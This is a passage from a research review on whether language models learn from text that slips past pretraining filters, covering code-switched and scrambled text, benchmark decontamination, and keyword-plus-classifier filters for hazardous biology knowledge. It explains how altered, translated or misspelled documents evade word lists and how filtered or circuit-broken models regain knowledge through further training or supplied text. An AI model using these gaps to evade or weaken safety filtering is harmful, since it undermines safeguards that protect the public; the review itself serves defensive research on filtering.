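Wang and colleagues later compared models trained from scratch with and without mixed-language documents. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens of English and only 600 million of Chinese. They then trained another after replacing every document that mixed the two languages with an unmixed one from the same source. For a control model, they replaced the same number of unmixed documents instead. On Chinese Wikipedia, the control model had a perplexity of 40.5 and the model trained without mixed documents had a perplexity of 66.0 (lower perplexity means better prediction). Their average accuracy on two Chinese tests was 37.9% and 32.8%, respectively.

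So removing those documents caused the loss, but it is less certain that the mixing itself mattered. The Chinese documents without any English probably covered somewhat different subjects from the rest, and a model that has never seen an English name in a Chinese sentence may do badly on Wikipedia for that reason alone.

Wang and colleagues also created artificial code-switching by inserting 100 million Chinese tokens into English documents. This improved the model's Chinese at least as much as adding 2 billion tokens of ordinary Chinese text. In English documents, replacing a word or sentence with its Chinese translation worked better than keeping the English and adding the translation in brackets. They suggest that a model may give less attention to the Chinese when the English next to it already gives the meaning. An English keyword filter misses the replaced text, which is the form that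 taught the models more.

Shao and colleagues got a different result with more balanced data. They trained 12 models of 1.35 billion parameters, each on 60 billion tokens of English and 60 billion of French, German or Spanish, and varied which bilingual documents the corpus contained. Removing all of them, about 2% of the data, cut the average translation score from 22.3 to 9.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Restoring only the documents with the same text in both languages raised it to 20.2. Restoring only the code-switched ones raised it to 12.4, even though there were about five times as many of them. The effect of the code-switched documents varied widely across translation directions. They nearly doubled the score for Spanish into English, from 8.3 to 16.0, but did not raise it for English into German.

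The two studies are easier to reconcile if mixed documents help mainly when a language is scarce. Wang and colleagues' model saw a hundred times more English than Chinese and had to rely heavily on English, whereas Shao and colleagues' models had plenty of text in both languages. The choice of languages probably matters too. In *Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training* (2026), code-switched training data generally helped small models of English and Dutch, but models of English and Chinese did worse with it than with ordinary bilingual training. Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, trained small models on English, Dutch and Chinese together and found that code-switching made the models represent equivalent sentences more similarly, particularly across different scripts. The effect lasted through later training on single-language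 documents. Similar representations should make it easier for a model to use in one language what it learned in another, but they don't guarantee it.

When Shao and colleagues trained models without any bilingual documents, the models lost about 10% on questions that crossed languages and at most 4% on tests of understanding and reasoning. This may be their most relevant result for documents written entirely in another language, because it suggests that a model doesn't need mixed documents to connect two languages. However, the cross-language questions came with a passage that contained the answer, so they again tested reading, such as answering an English question about a French passage. They didn't measure whether a model could answer from a French page it saw once in training. Experiments that train a model on translated test questions and then ask it the originals come closer to measuring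 this.

### A copy of English in different symbols

Real languages differ in grammar and subject matter as well as vocabulary, which makes it hard to tell what limits transfer between them. Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) removed those differences in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* by making an exact copy of English. They duplicated the model's vocabulary, so that every English token had a twin with a different number, and randomly assigned each text to the original or the copy. The model could learn that token 512 and its twin meant the same thing only from the similar ways they were used. For a model, this resembles a corpus in which some documents consistently use a completely unfamiliar spelling.

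When half the text was in the original version and half in the copy, the model failed to connect the two. Its perplexity was 26.1 on both, worse than the 25.3 of a model trained only on the original half. With 90% in the original and 10% in the copy, its perplexity on the copy was 32.8, much better than the 48.4 of a model trained only on the same 120 million tokens of copied text. A model trained only on the copy would have needed about twice as many tokens to do as well. When Schäfer and colleagues made ten versions of English, with half the text in one and the rest spread over the other nine, the model did as well on the rare versions as if it had trained on about 3.6 times as much text in them.

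Altered text is normally a small minority of a web corpus, so it resembles the unequal case. The experiment also supports a causal conclusion, since only the shares changed. But the transfer that Schäfer and colleagues measured so clearly ran from the common version to the rare one, with knowledge of ordinary English helping the model handle the copy. A developer worried about leakage wants to know the opposite, whether content that appears only in the altered version turns up in answers in ordinary English. The same results are less alarming on that question, because the 90/10 model performed on ordinary English as if it had been trained on that 90% of the tokens alone, and the other 10% added nothing measurable.

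That comparison is a weak test, because even perfect transfer would have improved perplexity only from about 22.5 to 21.9, and the original already contained all the general patterns in the copy. A fact that appeared only in the copy might still transfer, and Schäfer and colleagues found some reason to expect this. In the unequal case, a sentence changed the weights in a fairly similar direction whichever version it was in, with a similarity of 0.53 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.07 in the equal case. They didn't test this directly by planting such a fact. They also regard their results as an upper limit for real languages that share no vocabulary, and when they repeated the analysis with English and French, they couldn't establish that imbalance caused the transfer.

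### Training on scrambled and badly scanned text

Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, tested whether models can learn from misspelled text. They state that a trained model's tolerance of scrambled words doesn't show that a model could learn from such words. They trained three small BERT models on English Wikipedia, the first on the normal text. For the second, they sorted the inner letters of each word alphabetically and left the first and last in place, so "morel" became "meorl". For the third, they sorted all the letters. They then trained each model further on a standard set of language tasks and compared average scores.

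| Training text | 500,000 steps | 2 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.712 | not reported |
| Inner letters sorted | 0.675 | 0.709 |
| All letters sorted | 0.694 | 0.694 |

With four times as much training, the model given words with sorted inner letters almost matched the normal model's earlier score. The model given fully sorted words didn't improve, which Sperduti and Moreo take as a sign that full sorting destroys some information. Sorting only the inner letters destroys very little. In a corpus of British English, it made only 0.12% of distinct words identical to another word, as it does with "form" and "from". When an ordinary BERT model chose between such words using the rest of the sentence, it was right 96.6% of the time.

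So a model can learn a language from scrambled text, though it needs more training. But sorting turns each word into the same new string every time, and a tokeniser built on the sorted text can give frequent strings their own tokens. The model is learning a new vocabulary, much like the model with copied English, and Sperduti and Moreo acknowledge that it isn't really repairing misspellings. Real typos are inconsistent and appear among correct words, and a tokeniser built on clean text splits them into pieces.

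Scanning errors are closer to that situation. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on English text from before 1931, nearly all of it scanned from paper. In controlled experiments, they trained models on different transcriptions of the same historical texts. Averaged over 63 tests, raw output from conventional scanning software gave 30% of the learning efficiency of human transcription. Simple pattern-based cleaning raised this to 68%. Their sample of the raw text, a page from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, is so garbled in places that a person would also have trouble reading it.

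Although the damage was large, the models still learned from the damaged text. For a filter, the result for cleaned text may matter as much as the result for raw scans. Cleaning the text before filtering lets the word list match more terms, while cleaning it afterward helps the model learn from documents the filter missed.

### Facts and passages that a model picked up

Most of these experiments measure general skill in a language, but the talkie project gives an example of specific facts getting past a filter. To keep information about anything after 1930 out of the model, Levine and colleagues used a classifier based on n-grams (short sequences of words) to remove documents. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the 13-billion-parameter version also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations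 and the division of Germany. The information was patchy, and one published answer correctly names Roosevelt as president in 1936 but gives 1937 as the year he left office, eight years early.

The filter here worked on word patterns, but some target content passed it and the model learned facts from that content. This is one of the closest real parallels to leakage of hazardous knowledge, though the likely causes were different. Levine and colleagues mention misdated modern documents and modern introductions or footnotes in old books, all in ordinary spelling. They don't say how many there were, and facts about Roosevelt and the war are among the most frequently repeated of the twentieth century.

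In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how the effect of training on altered copies of a passage compares with that of exact copies. They added artificial 100-token passages and altered copies of them to data for further pretraining, then measured how easily they could tell from a model's predictions that it had seen the original passage. From this they calculated how many exact copies would have had the same effect. In four small models, a copy with a tenth of its tokens replaced counted for roughly 0.6 of an exact copy, and one with half its tokens replaced counted for 0.13 to 0.19. In one of the models, GPT-Neo, a copy with a random token inserted after every original token counted for 0.21.

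Paraphrases, which keep the meaning but change the words, counted for only 0.13 to 0.34. A copy with 15% of its tokens replaced at random counted for more, at 0.43, even though the replacements badly distort its meaning. Shilov and colleagues conclude that memorisation depends mostly on shared tokens and only slightly on shared meaning, though they caution that larger models trained from scratch might behave differently.

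These numbers measure a causal effect, but they don't carry over directly to a filtered corpus. Every set of altered copies included one exact copy of the passage, which a successful filter would have removed, so the experiment measures how much altered copies strengthen a model's memory of a passage when it has also been trained on the original. It also tests memory of a particular wording. A model trained on five paraphrases of a mushroom guide may fail to recognise the original sentences but still correctly answer where morels grow.

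### From languages to rare facts

Researchers do not appear to have published any experiment comparing the hazardous knowledge of models trained with and without altered hazardous text. Any conclusion about such knowledge has to be inferred from studies of languages, scrambled encyclopaedias and planted passages.

GPT-2's French doesn't show that a model could learn a laboratory method from ten garbled documents. The biggest weakness of that inference is the difference in repetition. A language repeats its common words and grammar in almost every sentence, so even a small share of a large corpus gives a model millions of examples, while a rare technical fact may appear in only a few documents. Ten documents that the filter missed, at 2,000 tokens each, would total 20,000 tokens, a six-thousandth of the copied English in Schäfer and colleagues' 90/10 experiment.

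On the other hand, the model has less to learn, because a model well into its pretraining already knows English, as does a person reading a badly typed page. If 3% of the words on a page are misspelled, the model can learn from the other 97% as usual, and it should need about as many such pages as clean ones. Pages that get past the filter because the writer used a synonym or a plain description need no decoding. For these mildly altered documents, it seems safer to assume that the model learns about as much as it would from clean ones than to rely on the alteration to prevent learning. A loss is more likely with heavily garbled text, though the scanning experiments suggest it would be partial.

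Filtering may make it harder for a model to connect an altered term with its correct spelling. A model can connect "chantrelle" with "chanterelle" if it has seen the correct spelling often enough to know it. If the filter has removed nearly every page with "chanterelle", the model may learn about a mushroom called "chantrelle" and fail to recognise it under its proper name. This would matter most for rare names that occur only in target content, and least for terms that also appear in harmless documents the filter keeps. Tests that use the standard spelling might also miss knowledge that a user could reach with the misspelled word. None of the experiments on altered training text tested for this effect.

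Documents in other languages are the hardest case to judge. They are clean text, so the model can easily learn from them, and a multilingual corpus may contain a great many. The model doesn't need to transfer knowledge between languages when a user asks in the document's language. If the user asks in English, the result depends on whether the model can use a rare fact in English after learning it in another language, which the experiments on mixed documents didn't test.

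## What test questions left in training data show

Benchmark decontamination, which removes test questions from training data, closely resembles keyword filtering and has been well measured. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for comparing models, and a model that has trained on the questions may score well without having the ability they are meant to test. Developers therefore search their training data for the questions, usually by matching strings, and delete what they find. A reworded or translated question can get past this search, just as altered text can get past a word list.

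Researchers can study leaked test questions more directly than leaked dangerous knowledge. They have a complete copy of the questions, so they can look for versions that the search missed. The questions are also harmless, so researchers can train a model on altered versions and then test it on the originals.

### How n-gram matching works

The developer lists every n-gram (a sequence of n consecutive words) in the benchmark and removes training documents that contain any of them. OpenAI used sequences of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4, according to *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023).

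A 60-word question contains 48 sequences of 13 words. Changing one word can alter up to 13 of them, and changing every thirteenth word, four words in all, alters all 48. Ordinary rewording changes far more words. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the opening of a maths problem changes from "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" to "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day". The numbers and the answer stay the same, but the two versions of the problem never share more than four words in a row.

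*Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) describes a corpus of computer-generated textbooks. Its developers removed 579 books that each shared at least one 13-gram with a test question, but they note that this check doesn't rule out paraphrased questions.

N-gram matching also produces false positives, because benchmarks quote texts that appear in many other places. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic model, reports converting variant Arabic spellings to a standard form so that they would match, then searching one dataset. The search flagged 111,089 lines, but only 15,689 (14%) matched anything specific to a test question. The others matched only shared text such as verses of the Quran and standard instructions. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports a similar problem in English, where three of twelve benchmarks had unusually many matches because the corpus contained the same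 encyclopaedic passages, not the answers.

### Training on reworded questions

To find out whether training on reworded test questions raises scores, Yang and colleagues had a language model rewrite the questions of several benchmarks and trained other models on the rewritten versions. One benchmark was MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects from abstract algebra to professional psychology. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 answered 54.8% of the original questions correctly before this training and 85.9% after it. On GSM8K, the set of school-level maths problems, its score rose from 28.7% to 95.3%. Training on the original questions gave 100%, so rewording them lowered the score only slightly.

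The researchers also tested 10-gram matching on questions from three MMLU subjects. It detected most of the exact copies but none of the reworded or translated versions. This is partly because of the study's design, since the researchers kept rewording the questions until a detector such as n-gram matching no longer recognised them. The experiment shows that reworded questions can escape string matching and still teach a model the answers, but not how often ordinary rewording escapes. The training was also intensive, with 16 passes over the MMLU questions.

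### Which languages carried over most

*Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (Yao, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) used translations as the altered versions. The researchers translated three English benchmarks into seven languages, continued pretraining two models on one translated benchmark at a time, and tested the models on the English originals. The table gives accuracy on MMLU and on MathQA, a set of maths problems.

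| Language of the training questions | Llama 3 8B, MMLU | Qwen1.5 7B, MMLU | Llama 3 8B, MathQA | Qwen1.5 7B, MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 63.8% | 60.1% | 42.0% | 39.0% |
| English | 98.0% | 97.9% | 97.8% | 95.6% |
| Spanish | 80.6% | 77.5% | 94.0% | 89.5% |
| Italian | 79.9% | 75.0% | 93.1% | 88.1% |
| French | 79.2% | 76.1% | 95.1% | 90.4% |
| German | 65.3% | 73.2% | 88.2% | 89.2% |
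| Chinese | 71.1% | 67.9% | 86.6% | 79.8% |
| Korean | 68.1% | 62.0% | 81.7% | 77.2% |
| Japanese | 66.2% | 62.3% | 84.1% | 77.0% |

Spanish, Italian and French carried over most, and Chinese, Korean and Japanese generally least. On MMLU, training in Spanish gave nearly half as much improvement as training in English, while training in Japanese gave 6% or 7% as much. Yao and colleagues suggest that the European languages share more word fragments with English, or perhaps more of its concepts. German fits this pattern in three of the four columns, but with Llama 3 on MMLU it carried over less than any of the Asian languages.

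MathQA scores improved much more than MMLU scores, probably because numbers and operations stay largely the same in translation. MMLU is therefore the better guide to factual knowledge. Its results show that a model can use in English what it learned from text in another language, at least after repeated training, although how much it can use depends heavily on the language. Experiments with mixed-language documents had left open whether a model could do this.

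On the third benchmark, a set of science questions called ARC-Challenge, five of the seven translations left Qwen1.5 with a lower score than before, perhaps because Llama 3 8B had translated the questions badly. The experiment had no comparison model trained on the same amount of unrelated foreign-language text, so it is hard to say how much of a small change came from the questions themselves.

The models may also have learned something quite narrow. Yao and colleagues replaced the wrong answers to each question with answers that were correct for other questions. A model that understood the subject should find this version easier, because most of the options are now unrelated to the question. The models trained on translations hardly improved, which suggests that they were largely recognising answers they had memorised.

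Checking for memorised wording did not reveal the leak when the model had seen the test questions in Spanish. The researchers gave Llama 3 an MMLU question and measured how much of the English answer text it could reproduce. The model trained on the questions in English scored 73%, and the one that had never seen them scored 10%. The model trained on them in Spanish scored 2%, so by this measure it looked less contaminated than the one that had never seen them.

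### Reworded questions in a real corpus

Researchers made the altered questions used in these experiments. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for altered questions that were already in the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its data. They searched for semantic duplicates. A training text is a semantic duplicate of a test question if learning to solve the text is enough to solve the question, even if the wording is completely different.

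They searched in two stages. First, a model converted each text into an embedding, here a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a whole passage. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists, so the closest matches are possible duplicates. They embedded a random 1% of the pretraining data and all of the post-training data. Then, for each question in two programming benchmarks, they gave a language model up to 100 of the closest passages from each of five datasets and asked which were real duplicates. A stronger model checked the accepted passages.

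Every question in MBPP, a benchmark of simple Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate in the pretraining data that was searched, as did 76% of the competition problems in the CodeForces benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues checked the first model's decisions against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. The model had missed up to 30% of some kinds of duplicate and wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. The true number of duplicates is therefore probably higher, especially as most of the pretraining data was not searched.

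They then ran published decontamination methods on the duplicates they had found.

| Method | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's 50-character match | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3's 13-gram match | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3's own method | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| All the tested methods together | 10.9% | 0.6% |

No single method removed more than 6.5%. This may understate recall, because Olmo 3's developers had already decontaminated their data, possibly removing the duplicates that were easiest to match. Probably few of the duplicates began as copies of a test question. For example, one MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which thousands of programmers must have written about independently. In this respect, the duplicates resemble web pages that happen to describe a listed subject in other words.

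The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in the data for Olmo 3's last training stage. Some leakage evidently comes from mistakes in running the filter rather than from altered text. The developers have since corrected this mistake.

### What the duplicates taught the models

To measure the effect of such duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues used MuSR, a benchmark that includes 250 short murder mysteries. They had found no duplicates of these in Olmo 3's data, so they could control which duplicates the models were trained on. They rewrote half of the mysteries, changing the story but keeping the logic that leads to the murderer, and trained Olmo 3 on the rewritten versions.

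Training a model on rewritten versions of half the mysteries raised its accuracy on that half from 66% to about 86%, and its accuracy on the other half rose by the same amount. Training on exact copies worked no better. Training on the passages closest in meaning to the mysteries, none of which were duplicates, hardly changed the score, so a similar subject wasn't enough to raise it.

Olmo 3 improved equally on mysteries it had never seen in any form, so it must have learned something general about how these puzzles work. The skill may have been narrow, though, because its score on another set of detective stories didn't improve. That result is weak evidence because the model scored only slightly above chance on that set to begin with.

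Other benchmarks gave different results. Training on reworded MBPP exercises raised accuracy by 8.7 percentage points on the exercises they were based on and 7.2 points on the rest. Training on reworded ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy from 37% to 28%.

Spiesberger and colleagues also ran an experiment with a more realistic number of duplicates. For MBPP, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of passages were semantic duplicates of a given question, or 4 in every 10,000 training examples. They applied this rate to MuSR by replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with four rewritten versions of each of 125 mysteries. After ten passes over the data, models trained on this mixture did better on the unseen mysteries than models trained only on ordinary examples, by 11.4 percentage points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3 and 11.4 for Qwen3.5.

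The rate of 4 in 10,000 applies to each mystery separately. Together, the rewritten mysteries made up 5% of the training data. That figure is probably more relevant to the unseen mysteries, since the models could learn the general pattern from all 500. The result for Olmo 3 is also less secure than the other two. Its advantage on unseen mysteries appeared only late in training, and more than half of it came from the comparison model's score falling from 57.4% to 51.0%.

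### A pretraining run with no visible effect

There is some evidence that decontamination makes little difference. In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) trained one model with 600 million parameters on 100 billion tokens of English web text and another on the same text after n-gram decontamination. They tested both on five benchmarks throughout training, and neither had a consistent advantage.

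This experiment used pretraining from scratch, so in that respect it is closer than the others to the situation of a developer who filters a corpus. But the two corpora were almost identical, because decontamination removed only 34,969 of about 155 million documents, or 0.02%. Two thirds of the matches were with BoolQ, a benchmark that wasn't one of the five tests. The two sets of ARC science questions, which were among the five, had only 266 matches in total. Any reworded questions stayed in both corpora, because the method removed only matching strings.

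The experiment suggests that a very small number of leaked documents may have no measurable effect on a small model when they are mixed with billions of tokens of other text. It provides little evidence about what would happen if more documents had leaked, or if the developer had also removed the reworded ones.

### Finding duplicates by meaning

In 2023, Yang and colleagues proposed combining an embedding search with a judging model, and developers now use versions of this method on their own training data. Embeddings alone are difficult to use because the developer has to choose how similar two texts must be before one is removed. With one multilingual embedding model, the same threshold caught nearly all the reworded sociology questions but hardly any of the American history ones. A lower threshold would have caught more of the history questions, but also more unrelated text in other subjects.

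In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA describes how it searched the post-training data of two models for questions from 30 benchmarks. For each question, it selected the roughly 20 training samples with the highest combined score for n-gram overlap and embedding similarity. If a sample was similar enough by either measure, a language model compared it with the question, classified how the two were related, and rated from 0 to 4 how unfair an advantage the sample would give. NVIDIA removed samples that scored 3 or 4 if they also copied or paraphrased the question or gave away the answer or the method.

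To estimate recall, NVIDIA altered benchmark questions in 13 ways, each at four strengths, and checked how many it could still match to the original. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, shared n-grams alone identified 26.3% of the altered questions, embeddings alone 61.2%, and the judging model 87.5%. None of the three methods wrongly flagged any of 731 unrelated questions. The next table gives recall for some of the alterations when NVIDIA used all three together. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

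| Alteration | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Changed capital letters | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| Translation | 94.7% | 79.4% |
| Added spaces | 92.7% | 93.9% |
| Changed characters | 88.5% | 84.8% |
| More general version of the problem | 73.6% | 65.0% |
| Missing words | 67.1% | 55.3% |

Translations were much harder to detect in the short science questions than in the long task descriptions. On both benchmarks, character changes were harder to detect than paraphrases, although the strongest character changes altered the text severely. NVIDIA counted every altered question it failed to detect as a miss, even when the original could no longer be identified from it, so the lower figures may somewhat understate how well detection worked.

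The search also found altered questions that nobody had planted. The training data contained Chinese translations of several problems from MATH-500, a maths benchmark, and some of these asked for a slightly different quantity, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. The translations shared almost no n-grams with the originals. A translation with a long enough formula might still match, but many problems are mostly words.

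Like any cascade, this method misses whatever its first stage doesn't select. It misses less than a cascade that begins with a word list, because embeddings can select a text that shares no words with the target. But it works by comparing each sample with a known question, and a developer who wants to remove dangerous knowledge has only examples to compare with, not a complete set of texts.

### How far the parallel goes

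The low recall of n-gram matching doesn't carry over directly to a keyword filter, because an n-gram match needs many words in the same order, while a keyword filter may need only one or two words anywhere in the document. The reworded problem about Janet still contains "ducks", "eggs" and "muffins", so a filter with those words on its list would catch it. Specialist terms often have no good substitute, so a paraphrase of a technical document may keep most of its keywords. The n-gram result applies better to translated text, since translation changes the keywords as well as their order.

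These studies barely cover misspelled text. NVIDIA measured whether its method could detect questions with changed characters, but no study trained a model on misspelled questions and then tested it on the correctly spelled versions.

Most of the benchmarks also differ from the material a filter targets because they test a skill, such as solving a puzzle or writing a short program. A model can improve at a skill by practising on similar examples, but it can't work out an arbitrary technical fact that way. The improvement on unseen murder mysteries therefore has no clear equivalent for a fact that appears in only one leaked document. MMLU is a closer comparison because many of its questions ask for facts, but a model only has to recognise the right answer among four, whereas someone following a laboratory method needs the model to produce the fact itself.

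The largest difference is probably the amount of exposure. Apart from the run by Idahl and colleagues, these experiments trained existing models on a small body of text, usually many times. Even the rate of 4 in 10,000 would mean 40,000 documents about a single test question in a corpus of 100 million. That is plausible for a common programming exercise, but not for a rare technical fact.

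## Keyword and classifier filters for dangerous knowledge

Two teams have studied dangerous technical knowledge more directly than the experiments on leaked test questions could, by removing text about dangerous subjects from a training corpus and training language models from scratch on the rest. In Deep Ignorance, O'Brien and colleagues used a word list, both alone and followed by a classifier. Chen and colleagues, at Anthropic, compared six ways of finding harmful documents and chose a classifier alone. Neither team tested deliberately altered text, but their filters show where such text could get through.

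### The Deep Ignorance word list

The WMDP test was released with two collections of biology papers, one of 24,453 papers containing the kind of knowledge the test covers and one of 66,360 papers on general biology. O'Brien and colleagues treated the first collection as target content and used 15,231 of its papers to build a word list. They used Llama 3.3 70B, a large open-weight model, to extract scientific terms that were unlikely to appear in ordinary text. They then asked the same model whether each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. Finally, they kept a term only if target papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in the labelled papers, which left 6,178 terms.

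A term could therefore stay on the list even if it appeared mostly in ordinary biology papers. A random sample of 100 entries includes "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine", "memory B cells" and "firefly luciferase", an enzyme that makes cells glow in laboratory tests.

The sample also includes "haemophagocytic lymphohistocytosis", an immune disorder whose second word should be spelt "lymphohistiocytosis". An exact search for this entry would miss every document that spells the name correctly. Another entry, "in situ hybridisation", doesn't match the American spelling, "hybridization". Other entries may cover the usual forms, and a paper on either subject would probably contain several more listed terms. Still, a list that a model extracts from real papers can reproduce their errors and spelling conventions.

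The filter flagged any document with two or more listed terms. When O'Brien and colleagues ran it on an English web corpus of about 410 million documents, it flagged roughly 34.5 million (8.42%). On a test collection of labelled papers, recall was 98.02% and precision was 58.28%. When they added web pages to the collection, recall was 98.21% and precision fell to 44.02%. The test documents came from much the same sources as the list, so recall on the web as a whole may be lower.

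### The classifier behind the list

The second stage was ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that O'Brien and colleagues trained on 198,184 labelled documents to recognise target content. Most of their expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so they worried that the classifier would do badly on other kinds of writing. To address this, they had another model rewrite each target paper as a lecture transcript, an exam and an article. They also had Llama 3.3 label about 75,000 web pages that the word list had flagged.

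The classifier scored flagged documents from 0 to 1, and the filter removed a document if any part of it scored above 0.0105. This threshold was so low that the classifier cleared a document only if it found almost no sign of target content. In the data for a shorter final training stage, the keyword list flagged 9.36% of documents and the classifier cleared nearly half of those, so the filter removed 4.96% of all documents.

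O'Brien and colleagues also made a version with the threshold at 0.5, which removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents. The classifier therefore judged that about one in nine of the documents flagged by the keyword list was more likely than not to be target content. If those judgements were roughly right, the list's precision on the web was closer to 11% than to the 44% or 58% it reached on the test collections, where target content was far more common.

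The two-stage filter added 0.83% to the computation needed to train one model. About half of that was used to generate the rewritten documents, and about 30% to run the classifier over the flagged ones. This estimate excludes the word search, which runs on CPUs and needs very little computation. The whole filtering process took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs.

### What the filtered models knew

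O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and then, in a final stage, on 50 billion tokens with more scientific papers and instructions. They varied the filter in each stage but kept the total amount of training the same.

They tested the models on two versions of WMDP's biology questions, because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right. For the "robust" version, they dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. The "cloze" version has 1,076 questions. For each one, the researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question and count the most probable answer as its choice, so the model never sees the options side by side. Guessing scores 25% on both versions. The table also gives scores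 on MMLU, the general test of 57 subjects.

| Filter in main stage | Filter in final stage | Robust multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% |
| Word list only | Word list only | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% |
| Word list only | List and classifier | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% |
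| List and classifier | Word list only | 36.75% | 25.19% | 43.16% |

All four filters lowered both scores by similar amounts. With about 1,000 questions in each test, gaps of one or two percentage points between filters could easily be due to chance. The filters differed mainly in how much harmless text they removed. Since the classifier returned many documents to the training data without clearly raising the scores, those documents probably contained little of the knowledge that WMDP tests for.

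On the cloze test, the filters removed essentially all of the measurable knowledge. This is the most direct evidence so far about natural leakage. A corpus of 410 million web documents must contain some target content that the list missed because it used typos, unusual terms or plain descriptions, but that content didn't raise the cloze score above chance. However, the model was fairly small, the corpus was in English, and even the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance. A larger model might learn more from the same leaked documents.

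The multiple-choice results are less clear. The model trained on data filtered with the word list alone scored about 10 points above chance, compared with 18 for the unfiltered model, so the filter removed only 42% of the above-chance score. The rest could come from leaked documents, general knowledge of biology, or clues in the answers that the robust version didn't eliminate.

In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues had a model rewrite biology documents to be false, then added them to the final training stage, hoping to suppress the target knowledge further. Instead, this often raised test scores. They suspect that familiarity with biology vocabulary helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. A score above chance is therefore weak evidence that target facts have leaked, since clues in the questions could plausibly explain it.

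### Further training and information in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of target papers over 10,000 steps. The models' scores rose but remained below the unfiltered model's. A model protected by circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's processing of harmful material, lost most of that protection early in the same training. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text also undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores.

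This is more than ten times the resistance of the post-training methods they compared, but O'Brien and colleagues don't consider it large in absolute terms. The longest run took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. They think suitable text may be harder to obtain than computing power, since the WMDP papers and questions cost over 200,000 dollars to produce. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows that rescaling some of a model's weights can change how quickly it relearns without changing its answers, so the missing information may not fully explain the slower relearning.

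Filtering gave little protection when the prompt contained the information. O'Brien and colleagues generated 1,000 questions from the abstracts of target papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given it. Circuit breaking prevented models from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood further training combined with supplied text.

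In autumn 2026, the study's lead author, O'Brien (2026), wrote on the forum LessWrong that the paper may have been too optimistic. O'Brien still thinks filtering prevents learning, but calls it insufficient for open-weight models, partly because one of the paper's assumptions no longer seems convincing to O'Brien. The paper assumed that a model with a search tool would add little to what a person could find with the same tool, but agents now do much of the work themselves.

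### The limit of a cascade

A short formula gives the most that a cascade can catch. Suppose that a corpus contains T target documents and that the list flags a share R₁ of them. The classifier then receives R₁ × T target documents. If it flags a share R₂ of those, the filter removes R₁ × R₂ × T, and its total recall is

R = R₁ × R₂.

Since the classifier's recall, R₂, can't exceed 1, total recall can't exceed the recall of the word list. If the list has 98% recall and the classifier has 95%, total recall is 93.1%. A better classifier or a lower threshold can raise this to 98% at most.

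Altered text lowers the keyword list's recall, R₁. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 target documents are altered, and that the list catches 98% of the unaltered ones but only 20% of the altered ones. It misses 18 unaltered documents and 80 altered ones, so its recall is 90.2%. Even a perfect classifier would leave those 98 documents in the training data, because it checks only the documents that the list flags.

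In this formula, R₂ is the classifier's recall on documents that the list has flagged. These documents contain at least two recognisable terms and may be easier to classify than the rest, so a developer who measures the classifier's recall on a general collection and multiplies it by the list's recall may get the wrong total.

The developer could instead remove a document if either filter flags it. This parallel arrangement misses only the documents that both filters miss, so if the filters make their mistakes independently, its recall is 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂). The next table compares the arrangements using invented rates for each filter.

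| Arrangement | Clean target text caught | Altered target text caught | Other text removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list alone | 98% | 20% | 8% |
| Classifier alone | 90% | 60% | 2% |
| Cascade | 88.2% | 12% | 0.16% |
| Parallel | 99.8% | 68% | 9.8% |

The cascade removes much less of the harmless text than either filter does on its own, but it also catches less of the altered text. In practice the contrast would be smaller, because filters tend to make some of the same mistakes. For example, a classifier can wrongly flag a harmless virology paper for the same reason that the paper matches the keyword list.

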